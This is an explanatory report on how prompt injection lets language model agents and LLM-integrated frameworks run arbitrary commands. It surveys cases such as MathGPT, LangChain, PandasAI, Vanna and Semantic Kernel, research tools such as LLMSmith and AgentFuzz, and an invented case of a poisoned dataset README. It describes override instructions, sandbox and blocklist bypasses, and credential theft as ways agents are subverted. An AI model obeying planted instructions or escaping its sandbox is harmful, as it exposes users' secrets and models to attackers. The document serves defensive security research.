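# Prompt injection and tool-use exploits that let language model agents run arbitrary commands on machine learning systems

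## How a language model comes to run commands on a machine learning system

Prompt injection is an attack on software that contains a language model. An attacker writes text that reaches the model and makes it do what the attacker wants instead of what its user asked for. With a chatbot, the damage may be limited to a silly answer, but it can be more serious when the software can take actions. An *agent* is a language model that software runs in a loop, carrying out the actions the model requests and returning the results to it. Many agents can run commands on a computer, so an attacker who steers one may gain *arbitrary command execution*, the ability to run commands of their choice on someone else's machine. Security engineers call it *remote code execution* when the attacker does this from another machine.

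Machine learning teams can give agents a lot of routine work, such as cleaning data, writing training code or finding out why a job crashed. The computers used for this work often also hold trained models and the credentials for the systems that deploy them. An injected command there can do ordinary damage, such as stealing a password, but it can also change what a model learns or which model reaches the public.

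### The agent loop

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the loop inside Codex CLI, OpenAI's command-line coding agent. Other agents work in much the same way.

1. The software assembles a prompt from the developer's instructions, a list of available tools and the user's request. A *tool* is a function the model may ask the software to run, such as a shell (the program that takes typed commands), a web search or a database query.
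2. The software turns the prompt into tokens, whole numbers that each stand for a fragment of text, and the model produces more tokens in response.
3. Those tokens, turned back into text, contain either a final message to the user or a request for a tool call, with the tool's name and the arguments for it.
4. If the model has requested a tool call, the software runs it, appends the output to the prompt and goes back to step 2.

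A language model requests a command by writing text in an agreed format, and ordinary software runs the command with whatever permissions that software has. In Bolin's worked example, a user asks for a diagram in a README, the text file that introduces a software project. The model requests a command that prints the file, the shell runs it, and the file's contents become part of the prompt. This README contained no planted text, but any that an attacker had added would have entered the prompt the same way.

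Text that arrives this way stays in the input because each new prompt begins with an exact copy of the previous one. A file that the agent opened in its second tool call is still there at its fiftieth, unless the software has condensed the conversation to save space. A single user request can set off hundreds of calls. Codex runs its own shell tool in a *sandbox*, a restricted environment that limits what running code can reach. The sandbox does not cover tools that users connect through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for linking models to tools and data sources, so those tools must enforce their own restrictions.

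### Instructions and data in one stream

A model can obey instructions in a README because its input doesn't firmly separate the README from the user's instructions. Before each pass, the software joins the whole conversation into one sequence of tokens, with special markers (role tags) showing where the user's message and a tool's output start. Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr (2026), in *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments*, point out that only these markers distinguish the parts of the sequence. The model processes planted instructions through the same mechanism as genuine ones.

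The tags indicate which instructions take priority. In Codex, system instructions outrank the developer's, and the developer's outrank the user's. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) describes the tool tag as meant to mark outside content that the model should use but never obey. Models are trained to follow this ranking, but the training doesn't guarantee that they will.

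Telephone networks once had the same underlying problem. They carried control signals on the same line as voices, so a caller who whistled the right tone could command the switch. Schneier (2024), in *LLMs’ Data-Control Path Insecurity*, recalls that the phone companies fixed this in the 1980s by moving the control signals to a separate channel, so that tones on the voice line no longer controlled the switch.

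Prompt injection is named after SQL injection, which exploits the same confusion. In SQL injection, a program builds a database query by pasting a visitor's input into a template, and the visitor types a fragment of query language where a name should go. Programmers solved this with parameterised queries, which send the query and the input to the database separately. In September 2022 Riley Goodside published examples in which GPT-3, asked to translate a passage, followed an instruction inside the passage instead. A day later Willison (2022) named the attack in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3* and hoped that model providers might offer something similar to parameterised queries. Niel Thiart pointed out that one GPT-3 model already took instruction and input as separate fields and was still vulnerable. By April 2023 Willison thought such a separation would be extremely difficult, if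 not impossible, with the architectures then in use.

*Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, calls the comparison with SQL injection dangerous because it leads developers to expect a complete fix. A database engine handles data and instructions differently, so programmers can keep them separate, but a language model only predicts the next token and makes no such distinction. David C prefers to treat the model as an "inherently confusable deputy", a helper with privileges that someone with fewer privileges can trick into misusing them. He recommends that designers assume some attacks will get through and limit the damage they can do.

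Ye and colleagues looked for the effect of role tags inside the models by training probes, small classifiers that read a model's internal activations and estimate which role a token belongs to. Every training passage appeared inside every kind of tag, so the probes could learn only the effect of the tags. The researchers then ran a short conversation about gardening through gpt-oss-20b, an OpenAI model with downloadable weights. The probe classified the model's reasoning passages by how they sounded, whatever the tags were. With the correct tags, it gave these passages an average probability of 85% of being reasoning. The average was 83% with all the tags removed and 85% with the entire conversation wrapped in user tags. In that last case, the same passages scored 2% as user text.

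This confusion correlated with real failures. Across 1,000 attempts to make agents leak data, Ye and colleagues found that attacks succeeded 2% of the time when the probes measured the least confusion and 70% of the time when they measured the most. The correlation alone does not show that the confusion caused the failures, because a probe measures what a classifier can extract from a model, which may not be what the model acts on. Stronger evidence came from a separate test, in which the researchers rewrote attack texts in a different style but kept their arguments, and the success rate fell from 61% to 10%.

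### Direct injection, indirect injection and jailbreaking

In *direct* prompt injection, the attacker types the text into the application. In *indirect* prompt injection, the attacker puts it in content that the model will later read while working for somebody else, and doesn't need to use the application. Greshake, Abdelnabi and colleagues (2023) introduced the indirect form in *Not what you've signed up for* and demonstrated it on Bing Chat, code-completion engines and test applications they had built with GPT-4. Their central claim was that processing untrusted text with a model is close to executing arbitrary code. They listed web pages, social media posts, emails, code imported from public repositories and documentation files as places where an attacker could put the text, and machine learning engineers work with most of these every day.

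The attacker does not need to know much about the victim's system. Greshake and colleagues observed that a model might work out the steps of an attack from a bare statement of the goal. According to Hofer and colleagues, this is possible because the agent's prompt usually already contains the tool descriptions and details of the environment, so the injected text only has to direct the model to them.

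*Jailbreaking* differs from prompt injection, though people often use the two terms interchangeably, which Willison (2024) complained about. By his definitions, reproduced in maxime.sh's *Prompt Injection versus Jailbreaking Definitions*, a jailbreak is an attempt to defeat the safety filters inside the model, whereas prompt injection depends on an application joining trusted and untrusted text. Usage still varies. Hofer and colleagues separate the two by what the adversary wants, and Ye and colleagues count a jailbreak as an injection when the user's text is disguised as something with more authority, such as the system's own instructions.

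A jailbreaker usually wants something the model should refuse to anyone, whereas a command delivered by prompt injection may be harmless in itself. It may be a request that engineers routinely make of agents, such as installing a package, copying a file or uploading a model. The command is an attack because of who asked for it, so a model that refused every harmful request could still carry it out.

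### Four links from text to command

A planted sentence can lead to a command that benefits an attacker only if four conditions are met. The attacker must control some text that the model will read. The model must act on that text. The program must have an *execution sink*, a point where it runs text as code or as a command. The process that runs the command must have access to something the attacker wants, whether files, keys, computing power, or a way into another system.

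If any of these conditions is missing, the attack fails or achieves little. Only the model's compliance is unpredictable, since the same text may work on one attempt and fail on the next. The other conditions depend mostly on how the system was set up, which an engineer can check by reading code and permission lists. Information-flow control, which labels data by source and restricts the actions it may influence, tries to stop the attack without relying on the model's judgment. The last condition determines how much harm a successful attack can do. David C equates the impact of a successful injection with the worst an attacker could do with direct use of the agent's tools.

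The simplest complete example is Ludwig-Ferdinand Stumpp's attack on MathGPT, dated 28 January 2023. MITRE's *ATLAS* (2020), a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems that has been kept up to date since, records the attack. MathGPT was a public web application that answered maths questions with GPT-3. The model was poor at exact calculation but better at writing programs to do it, so the application had it turn each question into Python code, ran the code, and showed the visitor both the code and the answer.

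Stumpp saw the code on the screen and suspected that the application executed whatever GPT-3 wrote. To test this, Stumpp told the model to ignore its instructions and made a harmless request unrelated to maths. The model wrote the program and the application ran it. Stumpp then got the model to write code that displayed the server's environment variables, which are settings that an operating system passes to a running program and which often contain developers' secrets. One of them was the API key that gave the application access to GPT-3. A thief could have used the key to run up charges on MathGPT's account, as MITRE (2023) noted in announcing the case. Stumpp also carried out a denial-of-service attack, which ties up a service so that others cannot use it.

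This attack had all four links. The visitor's text box supplied the text, GPT-3 followed it, the Python interpreter was the sink, and the key was the access. The injection was direct, and there was no loop because the application sent its results to the visitor and never back to the model. This also made theft easy, because the application printed the secret on the attacker's screen. An attacker who plants text in a document can't see the output this way, so the injected command must send something out over the network or change something on the machine.

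After Stumpp reported the flaw, the teams behind MathGPT and Streamlit, the framework it ran on, filtered some prompts and replaced the key, which made the exposed one useless. The filter was the weaker fix. David C warns against blocking known bad phrases because an attacker can always find another wording. There is no evidence in the record that the teams moved the interpreter away from the secrets. LLMSmith, a research tool, later searched the source code of whole frameworks for the same design.

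MITRE's case study is the only original account of this episode. AVID's *Achieving Code Execution in MathGPT via Prompt Injection* (2023), an entry in a public database of AI vulnerabilities, repeats its text with attribution. MITRE classes the case as an exercise, meaning a demonstration by a researcher. It shows that prompt injection can lead to code execution on a live public service, but not how often criminals have used it that way.

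### The parts of a machine learning pipeline

A *machine learning pipeline*, the chain from data collection through training and evaluation to a deployed model, offers an attacker more than MathGPT, which had one secret worth stealing. Permissions vary by team, but a coding agent that an engineer starts in their own terminal ordinarily runs under that engineer's account, unless someone has restricted it. The table shows the consequences.

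| Part of the pipeline | What it holds | What the agent can typically do |
|---|---|---|
| Datasets | Raw and labelled examples, often from third parties | Read them; write to them when it cleans or converts data |
| Notebooks | Documents that mix code, results and notes | Read, edit and run them |
| Training code | Scripts, settings and lists of required packages | Read and edit it, which is usually the agent's main job |
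| Training jobs | Running processes, logs and saved copies of the model | Read the logs; start jobs if the engineer may |
| Experiment tracker | Records of past runs and their scores | Read it; write to it through any job it starts |
| Evaluations | Test sets, scoring code and results | Run them; edit them if they share a folder with the training code |
| Model registry | The trained models that the organisation deploys | Read it; write to it only with the right credential |
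| Serving settings | The choice of which model answers users | Little or nothing, unless the agent also handles deployment |

MITRE lists registries, experiment trackers, notebooks and training pipelines among the places an intruder may move to next. It also says that AI agents are attractive targets because they commonly have more permissions than a standard user account.

Some machine learning files that look like data are programs, such as notebooks, which can run shell commands. In a 2022 demonstration that MITRE records, Tony Piazza showed how hidden code in a shared notebook could search a victim's online storage for saved models, once the victim had granted the notebook access to that storage. Model files can be more dangerous because many are pickle files, a Python format that can execute code when someone opens it. The security firm ReversingLabs found models on the public repository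 Hugging Face that gave an outsider control of the machine that loaded them. An agent that opens such a file just to inspect it can run an attacker's code without any prompt injection.

Credentials connect the parts of a machine learning system, and the attacks on Ray show how many can accumulate in one place. Ray is an open-source framework for running AI workloads across many machines. Its interface for submitting jobs did not require users to authenticate, and from September 2023 intruders ran their own commands on clusters that organisations had left open to the internet. Investigators from the firm Oligo found cloud keys, login keys and Hugging Face tokens on those clusters. MITRE notes that an intruder could use a stolen Hugging Face token to replace an organisation's models with malicious versions. The attacks did not involve a language model, so they are not evidence about prompt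 injection, but they do indicate what a command can reach once it runs on a training machine.

### An example: the failing training job

The following invented case serves as an example throughout. Every night, a company retrains a model that sorts customer messages. Some of the training data comes from a dataset that an outside group maintains and publishes with a README. One night the job fails, and in the morning an engineer asks a coding agent to find and fix the cause. The agent can use the shell. Its environment also holds a credential with write access to the model registry, because the job uploads each new model when training ends.

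The agent reads the log and finds that the script could not parse one column of the outside dataset. It opens the dataset's README to check whether the format has changed. It has, and the README explains the change correctly. But someone with access to the dataset's repository has also added a paragraph to the README, written like an installation note, that tells readers to run one more command.

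The attacker wrote that paragraph, and the injection is indirect. The attacker has never contacted the company and may not know that it exists.

The model may or may not act on the paragraph. The decision is difficult because READMEs are full of instructions, and the engineer wants the agent to follow some of them. A strict rule against obeying anything in a tool's output would stop the attack but also hinder the repair. If the model mistakes the paragraph for a step in the repair, it requests a shell call containing the attacker's command.

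The shell tool executes the attacker's text as a command. The software treats this call like the dozen before it. It may ask the engineer for approval, but the engineer sees a setup command in the middle of a setup task and may well approve it.

The attacker's command can reach whatever the engineer's account can, which here includes the registry credential. It could use that credential to replace the company's model. It could instead alter the data or the training script so that the company's own pipeline builds and uploads a bad model. This is probably harder to notice, since the registry would record a routine upload from the usual job.

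If the credential could only read the registry, the command could still copy the company's models but could not use that credential to replace them. Without a network connection, the command could not send the credential to anyone, but it could still edit the training script, which that night's job would then run with full rights.

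## Source code studies of frameworks that execute model-written code

Developers who want a model to run code often use a *framework*, a library of ready-made parts for building applications around a language model. A flaw in a framework can affect many applications. Since 2023, researchers have searched the source code of frameworks, and later of complete agents, for execution sinks (calls that run code or commands) that an attacker's text can reach.

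### The LangChain flaws of 2023

The first well-documented cases came from LangChain, a Python framework. Its "chains" put a user's question into a prompt template, send the prompt to a model and use the reply to call another service. One chain, llm_math, had the same design as MathGPT and the same flaw. Somebody reported it on LangChain's public issue tracker on 30 January 2023, two days after Stumpp's attack.

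NVIDIA's *Securing LLM Systems Against Prompt Injection* describes how the company's red team, which attacks systems to test them, independently found the same flaw and two others, all exploitable with instructions in ordinary English. In one of the other two, the model's reply determined which web address the server would fetch, so an attacker could redirect the request. This flaw, called *server-side request forgery*, is dangerous because a server can often reach internal machines that outsiders cannot. In the other, the chain ran database queries that the model had written, which allowed SQL injection.

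The llm_math flaw scored 9.8 on CVSS, the 0 to 10 scale for the severity of software vulnerabilities. LangChain blocked that exploit in version 0.0.141, but the other two flaws were still exploitable in version 0.0.193. LangChain eventually removed the affected chains from its core library. NVIDIA thought the chains had been there largely as examples of what the framework could do.

It advised treating everything a model produces as potentially malicious and running each call with the lowest privileges held by anyone whose text went into the prompt. In the failing training job, that includes the README's author, so the agent's next shell call would have no access to the model registry under this rule.

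### Tracing calls backwards from the sink

People found the LangChain flaws by looking closely at particular components. Liu, Deng and colleagues (2024), in *Demystifying RCE Vulnerabilities in LLM-Integrated Apps*, built a tool, LLMSmith, to search whole frameworks. They were looking for functions that a framework offers to application developers and that meet three conditions. The function takes the user's input, it involves a language model, and it ends up executing code that comes either from the model's reply or from the input itself. Slightly tidied, their formal version is:

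A(I) → ∃E [ E(C) ∧ (C ∈ M(I) ∨ C ∈ I) ]

Here A is the vulnerable function, I is the user's input, M(I) is the model's reply, E is a function that executes code, and C is the code. Calling A with I leads E to execute C, which came from either the reply or the input. The code comes from the input in cases where an attacker doesn't have to fool a model. For example, Langflow, a tool for building language model applications, had a code validation interface that outsiders could use to run code directly.

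LLMSmith works backwards from the sink. In Python the sink is usually exec or eval, which run text as code, or subprocess.run, which starts another program. The tool searches the codebase for files that mention the sink, finds the functions in them that call it, then traces their callers until it reaches a function meant for developers or runs out of callers. The resulting path is a *call chain*. One chain in LangChain leads from exec, through the method that runs a Python tool, to a function for asking questions about a data table.

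LLMSmith's backward search is fast because it skips most files. It analyzed LangChain, which has about 1,600 files, in about four seconds, while PyCG, a general tool that maps the calls in a Python project, had produced nothing after 24 hours. Across 11 frameworks, LLMSmith extracted 51 call chains, compared with 13 for PyCG, which was limited to one hour per framework.

A call chain shows that one function can lead to another, but not that an attacker's text can travel the whole way. The usual way to check is *taint analysis*, which marks untrusted data where it enters a program and tracks whether it reaches a sink. Tong Liu and colleagues judged taint analysis too slow for codebases of that size and checked the 51 chains by hand.

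### Twenty flaws in eleven frameworks

The paper has two false positive rates because of the hand check. The lower rate, 2.0%, is for extracting chains and corresponds to one wrong chain in 51. The higher rate, 13.7%, matches the seven chains that the researchers could not turn into arbitrary code execution. Some of these failed because an attacker had no control over the text that reached the sink, or because the framework protected it. The 13.7% rate is the relevant one for a developer wondering whether a reported chain is dangerous. LLMSmith also missed two of eight chains that depended on implicit calls, where Python runs a function that the code does not name outright. Its overall miss rate is unknown because there is no complete list of flaws to compare against.

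The team reported 20 vulnerabilities from these chains. Nineteen allowed code execution and one allowed an attacker to read and write files. Developers confirmed 17 of the 20, and the team received credit for 13 CVEs, the public identifiers of software vulnerabilities. Six of the 13 had a severity score of 9.8.

In most cases the framework executed the model's reply without checking it. A few frameworks used custom sandboxes, which the researchers escaped. LlamaIndex, another popular framework, patched its flaw, but the researchers bypassed the patch through a third-party library. Some frameworks were partly protected by accident because they wrapped the user's question in a long template. The model often failed to act on the short attack text inside the template until the researchers reworded it.

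Ten of the 11 frameworks had at least one of the flaws. The exception was Auto-GPT, an early general-purpose agent that ran model-written code in containers, which isolated the code from the host machine's data and privileges. However, an earlier flaw had let attackers escape by overwriting a container configuration file.

Eleven of the 20 flaws were in functions that answer questions about data tables, including PandasAI's. Like MathGPT, these functions run code that the model writes. People use them to explore data, so the process running the code often has a dataset open.

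An earlier stage of the work suggests that the result did not depend on a lucky choice of frameworks. In their conference talk *LLM4Shell*, Liu and Li reported 44 chains in eight frameworks, and 37 of those chains could run code. The paper added three frameworks with seven more chains, all of which could run code, judging by the totals.

### Attacks on live applications

The researchers then looked for public web applications built on the flawed functions. They searched GitHub for six of the functions and found 453 projects. They extracted web addresses from the projects' descriptions, and after filtering and manual checks they had 24 working applications whose source code they could read. To find applications with unpublished source code, they searched two app directories and social networks for keywords from those descriptions, which gave 136 candidates, 27 of them usable.

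The researchers first checked that each application worked, then tested whether it really ran code, because a model can invent convincing output. For example, they asked for the cryptographic hash of a random string, which a model without an interpreter is very unlikely to get right. Next they asked the application to run a harmless system command. If that failed, they tried again with text designed to override the application's instructions, or with code designed to escape a sandbox. Finally, they tested whether the server could contact an outside machine and whether they could open a remote shell, a command line on the server that someone elsewhere controls.

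The researchers successfully attacked 17 of the 51 applications, 16 through code execution and one through SQL injection. Seven of the 16 required no override or escape technique. The researchers obtained a remote shell on 14 applications and could obtain root access (full administrative control) on four of those. Two of the four were already running as root, and the other two had badly set file permissions.

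| Outcome | Source code known | Source code unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Exploited | 14 | 3 |
| Application malfunctioned | 7 | 6 |
| Application restricted what users could type | 1 | 2 |
| Application could not run code | 1 | 9 |
| Application ran code in the user's browser | 0 | 2 |
| Other or unidentified reason | 1 | 5 |

Of the 34 applications that resisted, 23 were either broken or unable to run code, so the overall success rate of one in three is a poor measure of how vulnerable applications that do run code are. Only 20 applications passed the test for genuine code execution, and 16 were vulnerable to remote code execution. Two applications ran model-written code in the browser, which removed the danger to the server because an attacker could reach only their own computer. Liu and colleagues found this design rare and attributed this partly to slow loading and a limited choice of Python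 libraries.

The attacks worked on 58.3% of the applications with known source and 11.1% of the others. The researchers attribute the gap to attackers being able to read the code. That probably helps, but how they chose the two groups could explain much of the gap. They picked the first group because its source code called a flawed function, and the second because its descriptions contained relevant keywords. A third of the second group couldn't run code at all. The comparison is weak evidence that keeping source code private protects an application.

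The researchers also showed what an intruder could do to other users, using a copy of one application that they hosted themselves. They edited the application's code to record the API keys that users typed in, and in another version to replace the application's answers. These changes would persist after the attacker's conversation with the model ended.

All the attacks on live applications were direct injections. The sink would execute the same code if the instruction came from a document, but these tests did not measure whether the model would follow instructions in a document as readily.

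### Fuzzing whole agents

In *Make Agent Defeat Agent*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), a different team with a similar name, tested complete agents by running them. Their tool, AgentFuzz, is a *fuzzer*, a program that feeds software varied inputs to find which ones cause trouble. Ordinary fuzzers make small random changes to their input, such as flipping a bit. Such changes are of little use against an agent, because it chooses its tools according to what a sentence means.

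AgentFuzz first locates the sinks in the agent's code and traces the calls that lead to them. A language model reads the names of the functions along the way, guesses what they are for, and writes a request that ought to make the agent use them. AgentFuzz sends the request to the agent, records which functions ran, and gives the request a score:

F = 0.5S + 0.5D − P

S is a language model's rating, from 0 to 10, of how well the functions that ran match the intended ones. D is 1/x, where x is the shortest distance in the program between the sink and any point the request reached. P is a penalty that grows each time AgentFuzz picks the same request or call chain, so that the search doesn't get stuck.

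AgentFuzz then revises the highest-scoring request. It may change the wording so that the agent selects a different tool, or change the data in the request to satisfy a condition in the code, such as a check for a particular keyword. It counts a flaw only when a harmless test value reaches the sink.

The researchers chose 20 open-source agents that offered a web service and had at least 1,000 stars (user bookmarks) on GitHub. AgentFuzz found 828 places where these agents called a sink, and it triggered 34 previously unknown flaws in 14 of the agents. These were 18 cases of code or command injection, ten of server-side request forgery, four of SQL injection, and two of template injection, where a program executes instructions hidden in a text template. The team confirmed by hand that an attacker could exploit all 34, although 14 required extra prompt injection text and five required a sandbox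 escape. The flaws had received 23 CVEs by publication.

Most calls to a sink were safe. The researchers reviewed 83 of the calls where AgentFuzz had found no flaw. In 78 of them, a user had no influence over what reached the sink, and in four the program's checks were strict enough. The remaining call had a real flaw, which AgentFuzz missed because exploiting it takes two messages, the first to store the attacker's text and the second to execute it. At that rate, the calls nobody reviewed would contain about ten more flaws, though an estimate based on one case is very rough.

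Fengyu Liu and colleagues noticed that agent developers often wrote their safeguards into the prompt, even where a check in code would have worked. TaskWeaver, an agent that Microsoft maintains, told its planning model to reject risky requests, but the researchers still got it to run code. Other developers had put the code-running tool in a container but left sinks elsewhere in the program. The researchers also found three flaws in AutoGPT, two of them template injections, although LLMSmith had found nothing exploitable in it.

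The team also ran LLMSmith on the same 20 agents, and 332 of its 342 alarms were false. In the LLMSmith study, chains were checked by hand before flaws were reported, whereas this comparison counted every chain as an alarm. LLMSmith missed 25 of the 35 flaws in the answer key, 16 of them because it looked for only three kinds of sink. The comparison favours AgentFuzz, since AgentFuzz itself had found nearly all the flaws in the key.

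### Treating the model's reply as the untrusted input

Running every agent is slow, and some are hard to set up. In *TaintP2X*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) returned to reading source code, this time with a full taint analysis. Conventional tools mark user input as untrusted and tend to lose track of it once it enters a model. TaintP2X marks the model's reply as untrusted instead. It recognises the interfaces of 49 model providers and 48 intermediary libraries, and follows the reply to any of 236 sink functions. A language model then discards unlikely cases, such as those with a fixed prompt that no outsider can influence.

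In a study of 4,772 open-source projects, He and colleagues reported 101 paths from a model's reply to a sink, meaning a sensitive operation that untrusted input should not reach. The paths were in 75 projects, and 74 of them led to code or command execution. The researchers sent 40 reports to developers, who had confirmed seven and fixed five by the time the paper appeared.

TaintP2X found flaws in 75 of 4,772 projects (1.6%), while AgentFuzz found them in 14 of 20 agents. Neither figure is a good estimate of how common the problem is. AgentFuzz tested popular agents with a web service, which are more likely to have something to attack. TaintP2X covered a much broader range, but its method can't follow code that a program loads or generates while running, so it will have missed some flaws.

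On a set of 35 published flaws, TaintP2X detected 27, LLMSmith 17 and AgentFuzz 7. These scores are hard to compare because AgentFuzz could not analyse 23 of the flaws, many of which were in frameworks rather than in applications it could run.

Two of the new flaws involved safeguards that could be bypassed. AnyNode, a component for the visual workflow tool ComfyUI, refused to run code containing certain forbidden functions, but its list omitted a function that model-written code could use to create files. The researchers recommended a list of permitted functions or a real sandbox. The coding tool gpt-engineer tried to keep the model's edits inside one folder, but it checked each file path before resolving where it led, so a path could pass the check and still point outside the folder. Resolving the path before checking it fixes the flaw.

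### Coding agents and their surroundings

Coding agents are designed to run commands, so finding a command-execution sink in an agent's source code is little evidence of a vulnerability. An auditor must also determine whether untrusted text can reach the sink despite the agent's safeguards. *AgentLens* (Lv, Chen and colleagues, 2026) took this approach with five widely used agents: Aider, Cline, Goose, MetaGPT and Roo-Code. It maps each agent's components, known weaknesses and built-in protections, then selects routes from an outside input to a sensitive operation. For each route, it writes a realistic conversation of several turns and runs it with the protections switched on.

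It confirmed 44 flaws in the five agents, including code injection, access to files outside the permitted folder, and server-side request forgery. Twelve have CVEs. On average, it took 40 minutes and tried 14 routes per agent, about nine of which led to a confirmed flaw. One weakness was in Aider, where one model can plan a change and another can carry it out. A setting switched off the check on the plan before the second model acted on it.

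Several teams have examined Langflow, and their results give a rough sense of how the searches have developed. LLMSmith found two flaws, AgentFuzz three and AgentLens 11. These counts don't show that Langflow became less safe, because the teams worked at different times and looked for different kinds of flaw. Lv and colleagues also tried *Agent Audit* (2026), a scanner that reads code and configuration files without running anything, and it found no confirmed flaws in Langflow.

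The underlying mistake has stayed the same since llm_math. A program passes a model's reply to a sensitive operation without an adequate check, and researchers now find this in more places. *Mitigating Taint-Style Vulnerabilities in MCP Servers via Security-Aware Tool Descriptions* (2026) addresses this class of flaw in MCP servers, the programs that supply agents with tools. *Agent Audit* also checks the settings for these connections, along with exposed credentials and excessive privileges. *Autonomy Comes with Costs* used fuzzing to test 20 popular agents for requests that make them use up their computing resources, and found 36 such flaws in 16 of them.

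Nearly all of this work concerns open-source software and leaves out closed commercial agents. LLMSmith, AgentFuzz and TaintP2X analyse only Python, the usual language for machine learning, but many local agents use JavaScript or TypeScript. According to *Local LLM Agents as Vulnerable Runtimes* (2026), existing taint analysers for those languages typically follow data from a web request to a database or a shell, but analysing agents requires following it from a prompt through a model to a tool. *Beyond Predefined Sinks* (2026) points out that even in Python, an agent's links to its tools may be hidden in plugins, in functions registered at run time, or on a remote MCP server.

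Source code does not contain everything an auditor needs. In the failing training job, a scan of the coding agent's source would find the shell tool but not the registry credential, which is in the agent's environment.

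## Vulnerability reports on data analysis and model-building tools

Vulnerability reports provide some information that source code doesn't, such as what an intruder would gain. To produce one, researchers run a single tool and build a working attack against it. A good report explains the damage and the repair as well as the flaw. Several well-documented cases involve tools that people use to query tables, search stored records or edit notebooks.

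### PandasAI

PandasAI is a Python library that lets users ask questions about a table of data in ordinary language, such as which five countries had the highest sales. A language model turns the question into Python or SQL code, and the library runs it. As with MathGPT, anyone who can type a question can influence the code.

In August 2023 Tong Liu, the lead author of the LLMSmith study, received credit under the name Lyutoon for finding a flaw that bypassed PandasAI's checks for dangerous code, according to Snyk's *Arbitrary Code Injection Affecting pandasai package* (2023). Wiz's *CVE-2023-39660* rates the flaw's severity at 9.8 and says the bypass worked by manipulating Python's built-in objects. Version 0.8.1 fixed that flaw but still had another, which OSV's *PandasAI vulnerable to arbitrary code execution* (2026) locates in a function whose name suggests it was meant to detect jailbreaks.

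While reviewing an internal analytics workflow that used a third-party library to turn questions into Python, NVIDIA's red team found a way to make the workflow run any command. NVIDIA's *How Code Execution Drives Key Risks in Agentic AI Systems* names the library as PandasAI in its acknowledgements and gives the flaw's number, CVE-2024-12366, in the case study. *PandasAI interactive prompt function can be exploited to run arbitrary Python code* (2025) describes the same flaw under the same number and credits NVIDIA's team. It is a notice from CERT/CC, a centre at Carnegie Mellon University that coordinates vulnerability disclosure.

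PandasAI inspected the model's code before running it, refusing certain imports and keeping a list of permitted libraries. But a permitted library imports other modules, and NVIDIA's code reached those modules through it. The team also bypassed a guardrail prompt in the analytics workflow that was meant to reject unsuitable requests.

In one test, NVIDIA replaced the language model with a stand-in that returned the same hostile code for any question, then asked an innocent question about sales. The test shows that PandasAI's filter would not have stopped this code once a model had written it, but not how easily someone could persuade a real model to write it.

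An attacker could do anything the PandasAI process could do. CERT/CC mentions taking over the machine, keeping access to it and attacking connected services.

Fixing the flaw took several attempts. NVIDIA reported it in June 2024, and in July PandasAI's maintainers blocked the attack NVIDIA had demonstrated. They confirmed that fix to CERT/CC on 20 November, but five days later NVIDIA sent a revised attack that still worked. By the time CERT/CC published its notice in February 2025, PandasAI had a setting with three levels of security and an optional sandbox. It also had an extra component, described in PandasAI's *Introduction to the Advanced Security Agent*, meant to detect questions likely to produce malicious code. NVIDIA considered the sandbox the only reliable boundary. It noted that the extra component relies on a language model's judgment and expected attackers to get around it.

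The sandbox runs the code in a container with no network connection. According to PandasAI's *Code Execution and Sandbox Environment*, developers have to install and turn on the sandbox themselves. The project strongly recommends it for public applications, untrusted input, production systems and sensitive data.

In March 2026, Eric-b reported a third vulnerability in the library in *Sinaptik AI PandasAI >= 3.0.0 Code Injection (CWE-94)* (2026). According to the report, version 3 had dropped the old checks on the code because the developers were moving to the sandbox, but the sandbox was off by default, so a default installation had neither protection. OpenCVE's *Sinaptik AI PandasAI Chat Message code_executor.py CodeExecutor.execute code injection* (2026) lists no fix and notes that Sinaptik AI did not respond. The entry lists versions up to 3.0.0 as affected, whereas Eric-b's report covers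 3.0.0 and later, so an engineer who trusted the entry might wrongly conclude that a later release was safe.

### Vanna's charts

Vanna, another Python library, turns questions into SQL queries. Researchers at JFrog, a software security company, suspected that an attacker could tamper with the queries, but they found a more serious problem in the charts. JFrog's *When Prompts Go Rogue* (2024) explains that Vanna draws a chart of each result by default. To do this, Vanna asks a model to write the plotting code and runs the reply with exec.

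An attacker's text reaches exec in two stages. First, a model turns the user's question into a query, which Vanna runs on the database. Vanna then sends a model the original question, the query and a description of the resulting table, asks for plotting code, and passes that code to exec. The first stage accidentally blocked JFrog's early attempts, because replies that weren't valid SQL caused database errors. JFrog then found a question that produced a valid query and still carried its instruction to the second stage. Its demonstration only listed the files in a directory, but an attacker could have run any Python code on the server.

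JFrog reports that Vanna's maintainer responded with a hardening guide, and mentions no change to the code. A guide helps only the developers who follow it. JFrog advised against relying on instructions in the prompt and recommended adding other protections, including a sandbox.

OSV's *vanna vulnerable to remote code execution caused by prompt injection* (2026) describes a flaw already reported in 2024. The entry, in a public database of open-source vulnerabilities, is dated 29 June 2026, gives a severity of 9.8, and says the flaw is present "in the latest version". It lists CVE-2024-5826 as another name for the flaw. Tong Liu's independent report received that number in 2024, shortly after JFrog's. OSV published the entry for JFrog's report, *Vanna prompt injection code execution*, two seconds earlier, and the entry for PandasAI's 2023 jailbreak function two seconds later. This looks like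 a bulk import of old records, with the 2024 wording left in place.

The entry lists 0.6.2 as the last affected version and lists no fixed version. Since 0.6.2 may have been the newest release when someone wrote the record, a higher version number is not good evidence of safety. The duplicate records also make flaws harder to count, because this single mistake in Vanna has two CVE numbers and at least two other database entries.

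### Semantic Kernel's search filter

PandasAI and Vanna are designed to run model-written code. Semantic Kernel, Microsoft's open-source framework for building agents, had a flaw in a feature that was meant to take only a search term from the model. Microsoft fixed this flaw and a second one, then described both in May 2026.

The feature searches a *vector store*, a collection of records that a program can search by similarity of meaning. Microsoft's researchers built an example agent that finds hotels. When a user asks for hotels in Paris, the model calls the search tool with "Paris" as the city. The framework first discards hotels in other cities, then ranks the rest by how well they match the request.

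Semantic Kernel filtered hotels by city by writing a one-line Python function that contained the city name and running it with eval. An attacker who could influence the model could have it supply a "city" that contained Python code, which the framework would paste into the function. SQL injection exploits the same mistake. In Microsoft's demonstration, a single prompt started the calculator program on the computer that hosted the agent, and an attacker could have started a different program the same way.

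Semantic Kernel's developers had added safeguards against this danger. The text had to be a single function of the expected kind. A validator checked it against a list of forbidden names, including those of functions that open files or import modules. The framework then ran the function without Python's usual built-in functions.

None of this stopped the attack. The hostile code sat inside a function of the expected kind, so it passed the first check. It used no names on the forbidden list and did not need the built-in functions.

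### Why blocklists fail in Python

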